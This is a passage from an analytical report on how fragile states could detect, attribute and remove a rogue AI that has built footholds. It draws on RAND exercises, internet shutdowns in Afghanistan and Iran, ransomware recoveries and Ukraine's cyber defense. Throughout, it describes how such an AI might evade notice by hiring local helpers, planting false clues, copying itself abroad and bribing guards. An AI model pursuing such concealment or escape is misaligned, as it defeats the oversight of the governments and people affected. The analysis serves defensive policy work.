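Disorder makes attribution harder even for a good investigator. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has 100 unexplained payments, one of them made by an AI. The investigator's test flags 90 percent of AI payments but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average it will flag 0.9 AI payments and about 5 others, so a flagged payment has about a 15 percent chance of being the AI's. If there are 1,000 unexplained payments and still only one from an AI, that chance drops below 2 percent, and an official who ignored a warning would almost always be right.

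### A rogue AI or a foreign government?

Rich states would also struggle to work out who was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the American research organization RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world. The players had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible.

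Their advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time.

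In the second half, set a week later, the organizers told the players that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted the government to be able to analyze AI models and trace attacks quickly, but noted that most people with those skills work for private companies. The government would also need the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing.

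The organizers deliberately withheld the culprit's identity, so the exercise can't show how often American investigators would fail to find a culprit, though it does show how damaging a wrong guess could be. It also involved an attack that no government could overlook, whereas an AI building a foothold would try to avoid attention. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players had to work out when a growing number of attacks by criminals using an AI model went from routine to a national crisis.

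Attackers have misled experts even in well-equipped countries. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers needed weeks to show that the clues were fake, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An AI could plant similar clues, and in a country at war people would already have a suspect in mind. If the Sudanese army's payroll system failed, its generals would probably blame the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group they are fighting, or its foreign backers.

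In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had kept records of its own models' test runs, so it could tell two organizations about break-ins that neither had detected. Nobody would have such records for a model running on stolen servers.

### Who else might be watching

Foreigners, villagers and shopkeepers can see a good deal of what happens in a fragile state, so they could notice an AI there, as could the state's officials. Each group would find some footholds and miss others. The judgments below follow from what each group can observe, and nobody has tested them against an AI.

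| Foothold | Satellite images | Foreign phone companies and security researchers | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software on a government server | Miss it | May see data leaving the country | Miss it |
| A few paid helpers | Miss them | May see payments made by phone | See the money, but not its source |
| A sponsored armed group | See its vehicles and camps | May see its calls and payments | See the group, but perhaps not its sponsor |
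| A fenced site with drones or servers | See it | See its connection, unless it uses satellite internet | See it |
| An AI adviser to the president | Miss it | See ordinary use of an AI service | Miss it |

Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge, against their own argument, that AI analysis of satellite images and other public sources could make war zones easier to observe. The harder problem would then be acting on what people saw. Something like this has already happened in Sudan. After the RSF captured the Darfur city of El Fasher in October 2025, when communications there were largely cut off, researchers at Yale University found signs of mass killing in satellite images within days. Satellites are good at finding large things outdoors, but they would have missed the nightly copying in Addis Ababa, and a picture of a camp doesn't show who is paying for it.

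Foreign phone companies can see much more of ordinary life. South Africa's MTN and Kuwait's Zain run networks in both Sudan and South Sudan. They know which numbers call each other and roughly where the callers are. An account that paid 200 strangers every Friday would stand out if anyone looked. But the companies mostly look for fraud that costs them money, so they would have little reason to investigate an AI that paid its bills. They also can't read encrypted messages or track anyone who switches to Starlink.

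Security researchers abroad sometimes notice what local staff miss, as the Japanese team did. That team had an advantage because the African Union's servers were communicating with a website that researchers already linked to Bronze President, whereas a new AI would have no known websites. Warnings also help only if somebody receives them. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, scans the internet every day and sends free reports about vulnerable and infected machines to national response teams. Technicians in Addis Ababa followed up the Japanese tip and found the servers, but in a country without a response team, the same tip might go unread.

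Close-knit communities often notice strangers and unexplained wealth, an ability that no index measures. In Somalia in the 1990s, nomads quickly spread the news when al-Qaeda's men arrived. People who know what their neighbors earn will also wonder how one of them could afford a new truck. Residents of some fragile states could therefore be better at noticing an AI's paid helpers than people in a rich city who don't know who lives next door.

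Watching for strangers would work less well against an AI that hired only local people, because no outsider would ever arrive. A helper's $200 a month could pass for money from a cousin in Minneapolis. Neighbors who became suspicious would probably think of smugglers, a foreign intelligence service or al-Shabaab before an AI. They might also keep quiet because they feared the helper's friends or because the helper bought from their shops.

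These observers probably wouldn't notice an AI that advised a president. It needs no camp or break-in, its servers can be in another country, and the traffic to them looks like any other customer's. The company that supplies the AI might find something if it examined the conversations, but it couldn't see them if the president's office ran its own copy of a downloadable model. That leaves the president's staff, but a clerk who noticed that the AI was now choosing the generals would have to report it to the president, who had allowed it.

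## Once it was found, could a fragile state cut it off or remove it?

A government that has found an AI can cut the AI's connections to stop it from acting in the country. It can also try to erase the AI from every machine and break up any group the AI has hired. Cutting connections is quicker, and it should be less disruptive where digitization is low. If South Sudan switched off the internet, most people would go on farming and trading, whereas a shutdown in Estonia would stop doctors from prescribing medicine in the usual way.

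### The price of switching off

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, estimates what a country loses when its government shuts down the internet for a day. Deloitte used research in 14 countries on how much economic growth rises when people use more mobile data. It added fixed-line use with a second set of estimates, then calculated the loss if all this use stopped.

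| Connectivity | Average GDP per person | Daily cost per 10 million people | Share of daily GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $43,500 | $23.6 million | 2.0% |
| Medium | $16,500 | $6.6 million | 1.5% |
| Low | $6,000 | $0.6 million | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Ten million people who each produce $6,000 a year produce about $164 million a day, and $0.6 million is about 0.4 percent of that. By this method, a highly connected country loses about five times the share of its income that a poorly connected one does.

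The low figure is the one that matters for fragile states, and it is probably the least reliable. Deloitte had little data on how businesses in poorly connected countries use the internet. The average income it gives for those countries is far above that of Afghanistan or South Sudan, and the estimates are ten years old. Deloitte also warned that its method may overstate the cost of a very short shutdown, and that long or repeated shutdowns would do much more damage.

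Iran's 2026 internet shutdown is a rough check on the medium figure. According to *Iran's two-wave internet blackout*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, Iran's communications minister put the direct losses at $35.7 million a day. Independent economists estimated $70 to $80 million a day, including indirect losses. Iran has about 90 million people, so the daily loss was roughly $4 million to $9 million per 10 million people, a range that includes Deloitte's $6.6 million. But Iranians are much poorer than the people in Deloitte's medium group, so the loss was a larger share of their income.

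Many governments already know how to order an internet shutdown. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, by Top10VPN, counted 212 major ones in 28 countries that year. Top10VPN reviews software for getting around censorship, so it has some interest in the subject. Some of the shutdowns lasted only a few hours, to stop students from cheating in exams. The report put the total cost at $19.7 billion, more than half of it in Russia.

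### Afghanistan's 48 hours

In 2025, the Taliban unintentionally tested how well a poorly connected country could do without its networks. In mid-September, they began cutting fiber-optic internet province by province, starting with Balkh, where a spokesman said the Taliban's leader had ordered it to "prevent vice." At 5 p.m. on September 29, they cut the fiber network nationwide. Mobile phone service depended on it, so calls and text messages stopped too. Dawn's *Mobile and internet restored across Afghanistan* put connectivity at 1 percent of normal. Service returned about 48 hours later.

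Only about 16 percent of Afghans use the internet, but the shutdown stopped much of the economy. The UN mission in Afghanistan interviewed 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces for *Out of reach* (UNAMA, 2025). Almost all banks closed, and cash machines stopped working. Customs officials could not process records, and hundreds of trucks waited at the Iranian border crossing of Zaranj. Flights stopped because air traffic control systems had gone offline, according to CBS News (2025). Aid workers at the Pakistani border had to register returning Afghans by hand and then ran out of cash to give them, so the camps filled up.

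People also died. A doctor in Badghis province told UNAMA that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short of staff and couldn't call doctors in. In Laghman, a hospital with a broken ambulance had to send someone to the provincial capital to ask for another. A pregnant woman with severe bleeding waited for hours, and her baby died.

Some services had a manual fallback. The police used high-frequency radios and sent messengers on motorcycles. Hospitals registered patients on paper, but one man with chest pains waited many hours for treatment. A dairy seller took taxis between her shopkeepers and broke even. These methods kept things going for two days, but with great difficulty, in a country where most people had lived without mobile phones until the 2000s.

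The losses were probably larger than Deloitte's method would indicate. One money changer estimated that his province had about 100 exchange shops, each earning $100 to $350 a day. The shutdown forced such shops to close, and if the other 33 provinces were similar, these shops alone lost between $340,000 and $1.2 million a day. Deloitte's 0.4 percent, applied to an Afghan economy of about $17 billion a year, gives less than $200,000 a day for the whole country. The gap is wide, though the extrapolation from one man's estimate is crude and customers may have postponed some of their business.

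Accounts differ on why the shutdown ended. A Taliban official said the prime minister had ordered service restored, according to Afghanistan International's *Internet Restored On Prime Minister’s Orders, Says Taliban Official* (2025). The interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani, had already visited the Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, in Kandahar and failed to change his mind, as Afghanistan International's *Taliban Interior Minister Fails To Reverse Internet Ban* (2025) reported during the blackout. Asia-Plus' *Split within the Taliban* (2026) summarizes a BBC investigation that found several ministers told the prime minister a long blackout would cripple banks and essential state services, then defied Akhundzada. New York Times reporters heard a similar account but could not verify it, according to Deccan Herald's *Afghanistan’s digital dark age*. The Taliban's spokesman called the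 BBC's report unfounded, according to Dawn's *Taliban leader’s speech lays bare ‘Kandahar vs Kabul’ divide* (2026).

If the BBC was right, the most powerful man in Afghanistan could keep the country offline only as long as ministers with their own armed followers tolerated it. A president with less authority might not be able to sustain even a two-day shutdown to cut off an AI that most people had never heard of.

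A government that shut off phones and the internet would also have to explain itself without them. The Taliban gave the public no reason for their shutdown, and rumors spread that American troops had landed at Bagram air base or that there had been a coup. One journalist told UNAMA that some Taliban officials had tried to flee. Radio and television stations that did not transmit over the internet stayed on the air, so a government that had planned ahead could have used them.

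### Fighting a rogue AI worldwide

Most discussion of how to stop a rogue AI is about stopping it worldwide. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined three actions the United States might take quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the globe and threatened humanity. He found none of them dependable.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, because the electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and without trying it, nobody can find out how many computers would survive. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the data centers, and so hurt people more than the AI.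 Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and respond with nuclear weapons.

Shutting down the global internet would be less destructive but harder. The large backbone networks could stop announcing the routes that data should take, but most of the companies that run them are probably outside the United States. Twelve organizations, nine of them American, run the root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If they switched off all the root servers, most lookups would fail within about a day, when stored copies expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A physical shutdown would mean disconnecting more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of submarine cables. Vermeer adds that even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without destroying it, and people would have to coordinate the rest of the fight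 offline.

The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. The hunter could have whole data centers to itself, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But the hunter might lose if it is tightly restricted, and giving it enough freedom to win could let it get out of control too. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative.

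### Would a national shutdown work better?

A fragile state trying to remove an AI from its own territory would avoid some of these problems. It would need to control only its own networks, which often connect to the outside world through a few cables. The Taliban cut off all of Afghanistan with one order. Vermeer's study deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, but suggested they would probably be better wherever people know which machines to target.

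Satellite internet makes a national shutdown less effective. During the Afghan blackout, Afghanistan International reached its sources through Starlink, and Afghans near the borders picked up Iranian and Pakistani phone signals. A state can try to jam satellite links, as the Iranian government reportedly did in January 2026, according to Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026). Jamming takes equipment and trained operators that few fragile states have, and it would have to cover any place where an AI's helpers might put a dish.

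Copies held abroad are a bigger problem. Vox points out that current AI models already run across several data centers, and that a rogue one could quickly copy itself to other servers. If an AI runs on rented machines in Virginia, an internet shutdown in South Sudan would block its access to the country without harming it. It could return once the connection was restored, unless somebody had found and closed its way in.

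A national shutdown is therefore useful mainly as a quarantine, during which technicians clean the country's machines. Cleaning every machine is hard. Suppose an AI has got into 20 government systems, and technicians have a 95 percent chance of cleaning each one properly. They would have only about a 36 percent chance of cleaning all 20 (0.95²⁰), and a single surviving copy could reinfect the rest. With three infected systems, the chance would be 86 percent. Having few systems does help here, provided the country has technicians that skilled.

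The quarantine also has to last until the cleaning is finished. Iran kept ordinary users off the global internet for about 88 days in 2026, the longest national shutdown on record, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*. It could do this because it had spent about two decades building domestic data centers, messaging apps and a national network designed to keep banks and government offices running. Even so, Chatham House reported that banking and local apps had stopped working during the January shutdown.

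Afghanistan had no such network, and its ministers seem to have given up after two days. Iran was better able to stay offline because it was more digitized. But its method would work less well against an AI than against protesters, because an AI already inside the national network would stay connected to everything else on it. Iran's isolation was also incomplete. The government gave approved people "white" SIM cards that still reached the global internet, and some of these ended up on the black market, where an AI's helpers could buy them.

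### Two small countries rebuild their networks

Recoveries from cyberattacks give some idea of how long it takes to clean compromised computer systems. In April 2022, the Russian-speaking criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million, which the government refused to pay. Officials shut down the tax and customs systems, and attacks on other institutions followed. On May 8, the day he took office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency. Conti doubled its demand and threatened to overthrow the government.

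Costa Rica never came close to losing its government, but its backup procedures soon came under strain. Customs officers went back to paper forms, containers piled up, and business groups estimated losses in the tens of millions of dollars a day. The finance ministry's payroll system also failed, and teachers protested because the state paid them too little or nothing. The main tax and customs systems came back in June, about two months after the attack. By then another group, Hive, had attacked the agency that runs the public hospitals, where staff used paper records for weeks and patients missed thousands of appointments.

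Vanuatu, a Pacific island state of about 320,000 people, lost its government network in early November 2022, just as a new prime minister took office. Official email and websites stopped working. Civil servants used private email accounts, their own laptops, and pen and paper. Residents had trouble paying taxes or renewing licenses. About a month later, the government had restored roughly 70 percent of its services.

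The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft helped Costa Rica, and the United States later gave it $25 million to improve its security. Australia sent specialists to Vanuatu. Helpers could fly in safely because neither country was at war, and they could do some of the work remotely because neither had cut itself off. A state that imposed an Afghan-style shutdown would lose the remote help, and if its airports also closed, specialists would have trouble getting there.

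Vanuatu coped better with working on paper than one might expect from its wealth, probably because its government had fewer computer systems and its economy relied less on them. That supports the idea that low digitization makes removal easier. But if Vanuatu had needed to stay offline until its services were mostly back, the shutdown would have lasted about 15 times as long as Afghanistan's.

These attacks were also easier to clean up than an AI takeover attempt would be. The criminals wanted money, so they announced themselves, and staff could see which systems had failed. An AI trying to keep its access would leave the systems running. Technicians often recover from ransomware by restoring backups made before the attack, but if an intruder had been present for a year, every backup from that year might contain it. Cleaning the computers also wouldn't stop the people an AI was paying to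 help it.

### Copying and buying defenses

Many proposals for dealing with dangerous AI accept that some of it will spread and rely on societies to adapt. They depend on a country having officials who know where AI is in use, engineers who can repair a power grid after an attack, and hospitals that can handle an engineered disease. Adapting may also require ministers who can reach someone at an AI company in an emergency, and institutions that people trust to make frightening announcements. Fragile states lack many of these things. If that is right, better defenses in the United States do not make it safe to release a dangerous model worldwide, because the model will also reach countries without those defenses.

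Poor countries may not have to develop every defense themselves. Airports around the world copied new security checks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Software is even easier to copy, so once one country has written a good tool for detecting AI intrusions, others could install it the same day. Governments can also pay a foreign company to protect them.

Within weeks of the first attack on Costa Rica, Spain gave the country software that blocks many kinds of ransomware. But when Hive struck, the hospital agency had reportedly installed it on only a few of its many computers. Someone still has to install a tool, keep it running and respond to its alarms. Airport checks likewise depend on guards who turn up and refuse bribes. A government can avoid some of these problems by buying protection, but it then depends on the seller, which could raise its prices, leave, or lose control of its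 own AI.

The argument is weakest when it treats all developing countries alike. India has more software engineers than most rich countries and could build many defenses itself, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo would struggle to. In some places, so few people may be able to use advanced AI that criminals rarely misuse it. This scarcity of users would help less against an AI acting on its own, which needs no skilled local user.

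Physical safeguards might depend less on strong institutions. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Defenders could therefore keep important machines off all networks, encrypt data, or require several people to approve a dangerous action. These measures would work no matter who built the AI, which matters to fragile states because they have no say over what foreign companies train or release.

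But people can carry an attack past a physical barrier. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives. Requiring approval from several guards helps only if they are hard to corrupt and independent of each other. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading or bribing each of three independent guards, it has a 0.1 percent chance of getting all three. If the guards have gone unpaid for months and the chance for each is 50 percent, the chance of getting all three rises to 12.5 percent. If all three obey the same commander, the AI needs to win over only the commander.

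AI itself could become the most valuable defense, but poor governments have not been among the first to get it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for a general release. It gave the model to named partners, which included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase but no governments, and to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

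Fragile states may still benefit. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a ministry in Juba can get the fix too, if it runs a licensed copy and someone installs the update. But the partners would have no reason to check custom software that only a few poor governments use. Early access gives defenders a head start on attackers, who can usually download a comparable model some months later. A ministry that gets such a model only when everyone else does has no head start. There is little evidence of what low-income governments have received since April, and cheaper public models may already be good enough to find many of the simple flaws in their systems.

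### Entering contested territory

Some footholds can't be removed remotely. If an AI had servers in a guarded compound or was paying a militia, someone would have to go there, and Kempkey and colleagues warn that the authority, access and security needed to do that may be missing in a war zone.

For most of the period from April 2023 to March 2025, Sudan's army-led government had the legal right to inspect the phone companies' data centers in Khartoum but could not reach them, because the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, held that part of the city. An AI in those data centers could have kept running for nearly two years after someone discovered it, unless the paramilitaries switched it off.

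The closest existing parallel may be the scam compounds of eastern Myanmar. In these walled sites near the Thai border, many protected by local militias, criminal gangs defraud people around the world over the internet. Thailand knew where the compounds were, and in February 2025 it cut the power and internet connections that ran across the border to them. According to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability*, the gangs responded by using more satellite internet. Phone data from eight large compounds showed 2,492 Starlink connections in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Frontline reported that 14 of 21 known compounds had added buildings during the year and that some had put up solar panels.

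In October 2025, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the largest scam compounds, and found 30 sets of Starlink equipment. SpaceX then said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centers in Myanmar, so a company abroad had cut off about 80 times as many kits as the soldiers had found. The Record could not establish when SpaceX had done this (*SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*), and some terminals reportedly stayed online. The army demolished buildings at KK Park and moved on to another compound, Shwe Kokko, but the fraud continued, PBS reported in *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams*.

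The gangs were easy to see and slow to move because they had thousands of workers to house and feed. An AI with a fast connection could copy itself to another site in minutes. It would be more vulnerable in one way, because it would soon lose its guards if it ran out of money, while the gangs had a large and steady income to pay the militias. The Myanmar case also suggests that a fragile state's best chance of removing an AI may depend on foreign companies. SpaceX could disable terminals in places the army didn't control, but nobody in Myanmar could order it to. The Stimson Center notes that international space law was written before commercial satellite internet became common and gives governments few ways to hold such companies accountable.

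Two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo show how much security affects removing something that copies itself. In May 2018, the government declared an outbreak in Équateur province, in the peaceful west. Health workers had an effective vaccine and plenty of foreign help, and ended the outbreak in 11 weeks, after 33 deaths. A week after that outbreak ended, the government declared another in North Kivu, in the east, where dozens of armed groups were active and many residents distrusted the authorities. Attackers burned treatment centers and killed health workers. Health workers had the same vaccine and even more foreign help, but they needed almost two years to end the outbreak, and about 2,300 people died.

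North Kivu is also more crowded than Équateur, so violence does not explain the whole difference. No armed group stood to gain from keeping the virus alive, but an AI could pay one to keep the technicians out.

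## What does Ukraine's wartime cyber defense show?

Ukrainians still bank, pay taxes and renew documents online, although Russia began attacking Ukrainian networks in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. War kept Sudan's government out of its phone companies' data centers for nearly two years and helped Ebola survive in North Kivu. It can also weaken digital defenses, as engineers leave for the front or for safety abroad, the power fails, and officials have more urgent work than reading server logs. Ukraine is the best-documented test of whether war makes any country an easy digital target.

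### From NotPetya to the state registries

Ukraine has suffered some of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, and two of the worst came well into the war. The figures below come from official statements and press reports, and some are rough.

| Attack | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About a tenth of the country's computers, by an official estimate | Days for many services, weeks for others |
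| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Weeks, because Viasat had to replace many modems |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Phone and internet service for about 24 million customers | About eight days |
| State registries, December 2024 | About 60 justice ministry databases | A few weeks |
| Ukrainian Railways, March 2025 | Online ticket sales | Several days |

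NotPetya came after two attacks on Ukraine's power grid, in 2015 and 2016. Russian military hackers broke into the small firm behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes, and sent out NotPetya through its updates. NotPetya scrambled each computer's files and demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because nobody could reverse the damage. Card terminals stopped working, and workers at Chernobyl measured radiation by hand. NotPetya also spread abroad, and the White House put the worldwide cost at $10 billion. Engineers at the Danish shipping company Maersk had not made an isolated backup of the directory that its whole network relied on, and the company lost almost every copy. Wired reported that one copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had knocked the office offline before the attack.

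About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on February 24, 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems on Viasat's satellite internet service by overwriting part of their memory. It is still unclear how much this hurt the Ukrainian army, and Bateman (2022) describes the conflicting accounts in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications," then said there was no information that military communications had suffered. CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine*, an early review from a Washington think tank, concluded that Russia gained no military advantage.

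The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest phone company, has the most bearing on AI takeover. On December 12, 2023, hackers wiped thousands of its servers and computers. Cash machines lost their connections, air raid sirens failed in parts of the Kyiv region, and workers in Lviv had to switch off street lights by hand. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside since at least May and had probably had full access since November. He thought they could have located phones and read text messages, though Kyivstar denied that any customer data had leaked. The hackers spent about seven months inside a company that served more than half the population, even though Ukraine had been under cyberattack for nearly a decade.

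A year later, hackers took down the justice ministry's registers of property, companies, births and marriages. For a few weeks Ukrainians couldn't sell cars, file legal claims or register marriages digitally, and registry offices handled some of this on paper. A pro-Russian group claimed to have deleted backups in Poland too, but the ministry evidently had other copies, because it restored the registers. Brigadier General Oleksandr Potii, who heads Ukraine's cyber defense service, told Estonia's cybersecurity agency, RIA, in the interview *Head of SSSCIP* that the key to recovery was keeping backups isolated from the systems in daily use.

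The attack on the railways did less harm. Passengers queued at ticket offices while the website and app were down, but the trains kept to their timetables, according to RIA's *War in Ukraine’s cyberspace*.

In each of these cases, the attackers revealed their presence by breaking something. None of the attacks gave Russia lasting control of a Ukrainian institution.

### More incidents, few serious ones

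CERT-UA, Ukraine's national response team, handled 2,541 incidents in 2023 and 4,315 in 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s State Special Communications Service reports decrease in critical-level cyberattacks by Russia* (2025). The total rose to 5,927 in 2025, according to dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%* (2026). CERT-UA recorded 3,137 in the first half of 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *У першому півріччі CERT-UA зафіксувала 3137 кіберінцидентів*. By these totals alone, Ukraine's position seems to be getting steadily worse.

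But very few of the incidents were serious. The 2025 figures below come from *Cyber Threats*, a report by SSSCIP, the state service that Potii heads. The number of high-severity incidents for 2026 is calculated from a reported 20 percent fall.

| Half-year | All incidents | Critical | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 3,018 | 1 | 6 |
| July–December 2025 | 2,909 | 0 | 5 |
| January–June 2026 | 3,137 | 1 | 4 |

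Fewer than one incident in 500 was high or critical in severity. These incidents were too few to show a trend within this period, and the half-year without a critical incident may have been luck. But Potii told Ukrinform that high and critical incidents had also fallen between 2022 and 2024, while the total number of incidents rose.

A response team can count only the incidents somebody notices, so better detection raises the total. If, hypothetically, Ukrainians noticed half of all incidents in 2024 and 70 percent in 2025, the true number fell slightly, from about 8,630 to about 8,470, even though the recorded number rose by 37 percent. CERT-UA attributed the 2025 increase partly to better detection and greater public awareness, and partly to more intense attacks. More than half of the increase came from phishing cases, which rose from 843 to 1,727, and that count can rise when officials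 recognize and report fraudulent emails. In the second half of 2025, CERT-UA saw slightly more distribution of malware but fewer infections, which would fit with people having become harder to fool. Similarly, a fragile state that reports almost no incidents may have nobody looking for them.

These are Ukraine's own figures. Bateman points out that Ukraine has reason to sound upbeat, because it needs foreign support and high morale, and that its officials have sometimes claimed implausible successes. The figures are also incomplete, since military units handle many of their own incidents. But no government could hide another outage on the scale of Kyivstar's, and outsiders saw none in 2025. RIA, the Estonian agency, called 2025 the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack that had a major impact on society, even though Microsoft had ranked Ukraine as the European country that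 state-backed hackers targeted most. RIA also warned against drawing far-reaching conclusions from one good year, because serious attacks take long and well-hidden preparation.

That warning matters more for AI than the totals do. Hackers were already inside Kyivstar in November 2023, but they would not have appeared in any severity table. In late 2025, SSSCIP noticed attackers beginning to move from quick data theft toward lasting access. Some tried old passwords on systems they had broken into before, and sometimes got in again because the victim had restored the service without fixing the original weakness.

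### What Ukraine changed

Ukrainian law kept much of the state's data on servers inside the country until Parliament loosened the rules in February 2022, shortly before the invasion. Agencies then copied their databases to cloud servers abroad, starting with the databases the economy needed most. Ukrainian officials credit the move with saving the country's digital services. In the early days of the war, a cruise missile reportedly damaged a government data center, and officials said they lost nothing because they had backups. But Bateman notes that the move to the cloud may barely have begun by then and was still going on in late July, so it can't explain how Ukraine got through the first weeks.

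Ukraine also built a central system for detecting intruders, which monitors traffic through sensors on participating organizations' networks and collects alerts from security programs on individual computers. By the end of 2025 it covered more than 46,500 workstations and servers, according to the State Cyber Protection Centre's *Vulnerability Detection and Cyber Incident/Cyber Attack Response System*. Its staff processed about 17,300 suspicious events that year and reported 730 incidents. They added that most of the tricks attackers use to get in fail when employees use accounts without administrator rights and computers have basic security settings.

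A poor country could afford some of this. The settings cost almost nothing, and a government with 2,000 computers would need far less equipment than Ukraine's. Staffing the system and persuading rival ministries to join it would be harder.

A central team can also use what it learns from one victim to warn others. In February 2025, Ukrainian analysts looking into malicious emails from Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, found signs of the same campaign at more than 20 logistics companies and 25 developers of industrial control systems. Potii told RIA that this discovery let them stop the attack before it succeeded. In another case, investigators changed the passwords at a critical infrastructure facility and watched for anyone trying the old ones. The attempts came from Ukrainian internet addresses belonging to hacked network devices that Sandworm was using to hide where it was connecting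 from. The investigators could then monitor those devices to find other victims.

Wartime cyber defense takes experience. In *Wartime Ukraine offers global lessons on the future of cyber resilience*, Bakalynskyi and McDonough (2026) argue that people have been decisive in Ukraine, because thousands of professionals from companies, universities and volunteer groups have joined the defense since 2014. They also warn that a country can't keep improvising under permanent mobilization.

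Ukraine also had foreign help. From about 2017, the United States expanded its programs to strengthen Ukrainian cybersecurity, and other governments paid for similar work. After the invasion, technology companies supplied cloud storage, security software and warnings about new attacks, and Starlink kept many front-line units connected.

### Ukrainian strength or Russian weakness?

Russia may simply have attacked badly. Bateman, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considered 25 possible reasons Russian cyber operations had so little effect on the first nine months of the war. Fifteen concern Russia's limits and choices, five Ukraine's networks and defenses, and five foreign help.

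He rated six of them as highly important. Russia had too few hackers for a war of that size, and it was slow to replace its malware after using it. Ukraine's internet had many providers and exchange points, so Russia had no obvious place to cut it. The other three were cloud storage, the work of security companies, and Starlink.

The shortage of hackers is easy to believe. Russia sent more than 150,000 troops into a country of 44 million people and struck thousands of targets from a distance. Its significant known cyberattacks were the Viasat hack, two failed attempts on industrial control systems and a few dozen operations that deleted data. These attacks peaked around the invasion, when Russia used up its stockpiled tools, and fell sharply within weeks. Conventional weapons did far more damage to the same kinds of target.

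Bateman gave a moderate rating to several other Russian failings. Russia's leaders grossly underestimated Ukraine, so they probably ignored what their hackers learned about it. Russian artillery was too imprecise for stolen information to help much. Soldiers in occupied towns relied on violence and intimidation, and seldom used careful intelligence to identify people who might resist.

One of Bateman's low ratings bears on the few-levers claim. Much of Ukraine's army used Soviet-era equipment with little or no network connection, which might have protected it. Bateman knew of no reported hacks of this equipment, but he also found no credible reports of anyone hacking Ukraine's modern, networked weapons. Having fewer connections doesn't seem to have made much difference.

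Bateman also gave little weight to Ukraine's years of practice against Russian hackers. If practice favored defenders, he reasoned, state hackers everywhere would gradually do worse against their usual targets, and they don't seem to. CSIS, like Bakalynskyi and McDonough, thinks the experience since 2014 did help. Bateman may disagree with them less than it seems, because he gave moderate weight to the training, money and staff that Ukraine and its partners put into defense. Ukraine suffered three exceptionally damaging attacks from 2015 to 2017 and none as serious from 2018 until the invasion. Attackers also learn, so a defender may need practice just to keep up.

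Bateman concluded that reversing one or two of these factors probably would not have made the Russian campaign succeed. Ukraine's defense is therefore hard to copy, because nobody can say which parts of it were necessary. A country that bought the sensors but had none of the other parts could not expect the same result.

His study has two limits as evidence about AI. He finished it in December 2022, before the attacks on Kyivstar and the registries, which suggest that Russian hackers could still do serious damage when they had months to prepare. He was also judging how much the hackers affected the war. They could have had little effect on it while holding access to a great many systems, and access is what matters first for an AI seeking a foothold.

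### Drones against data centers

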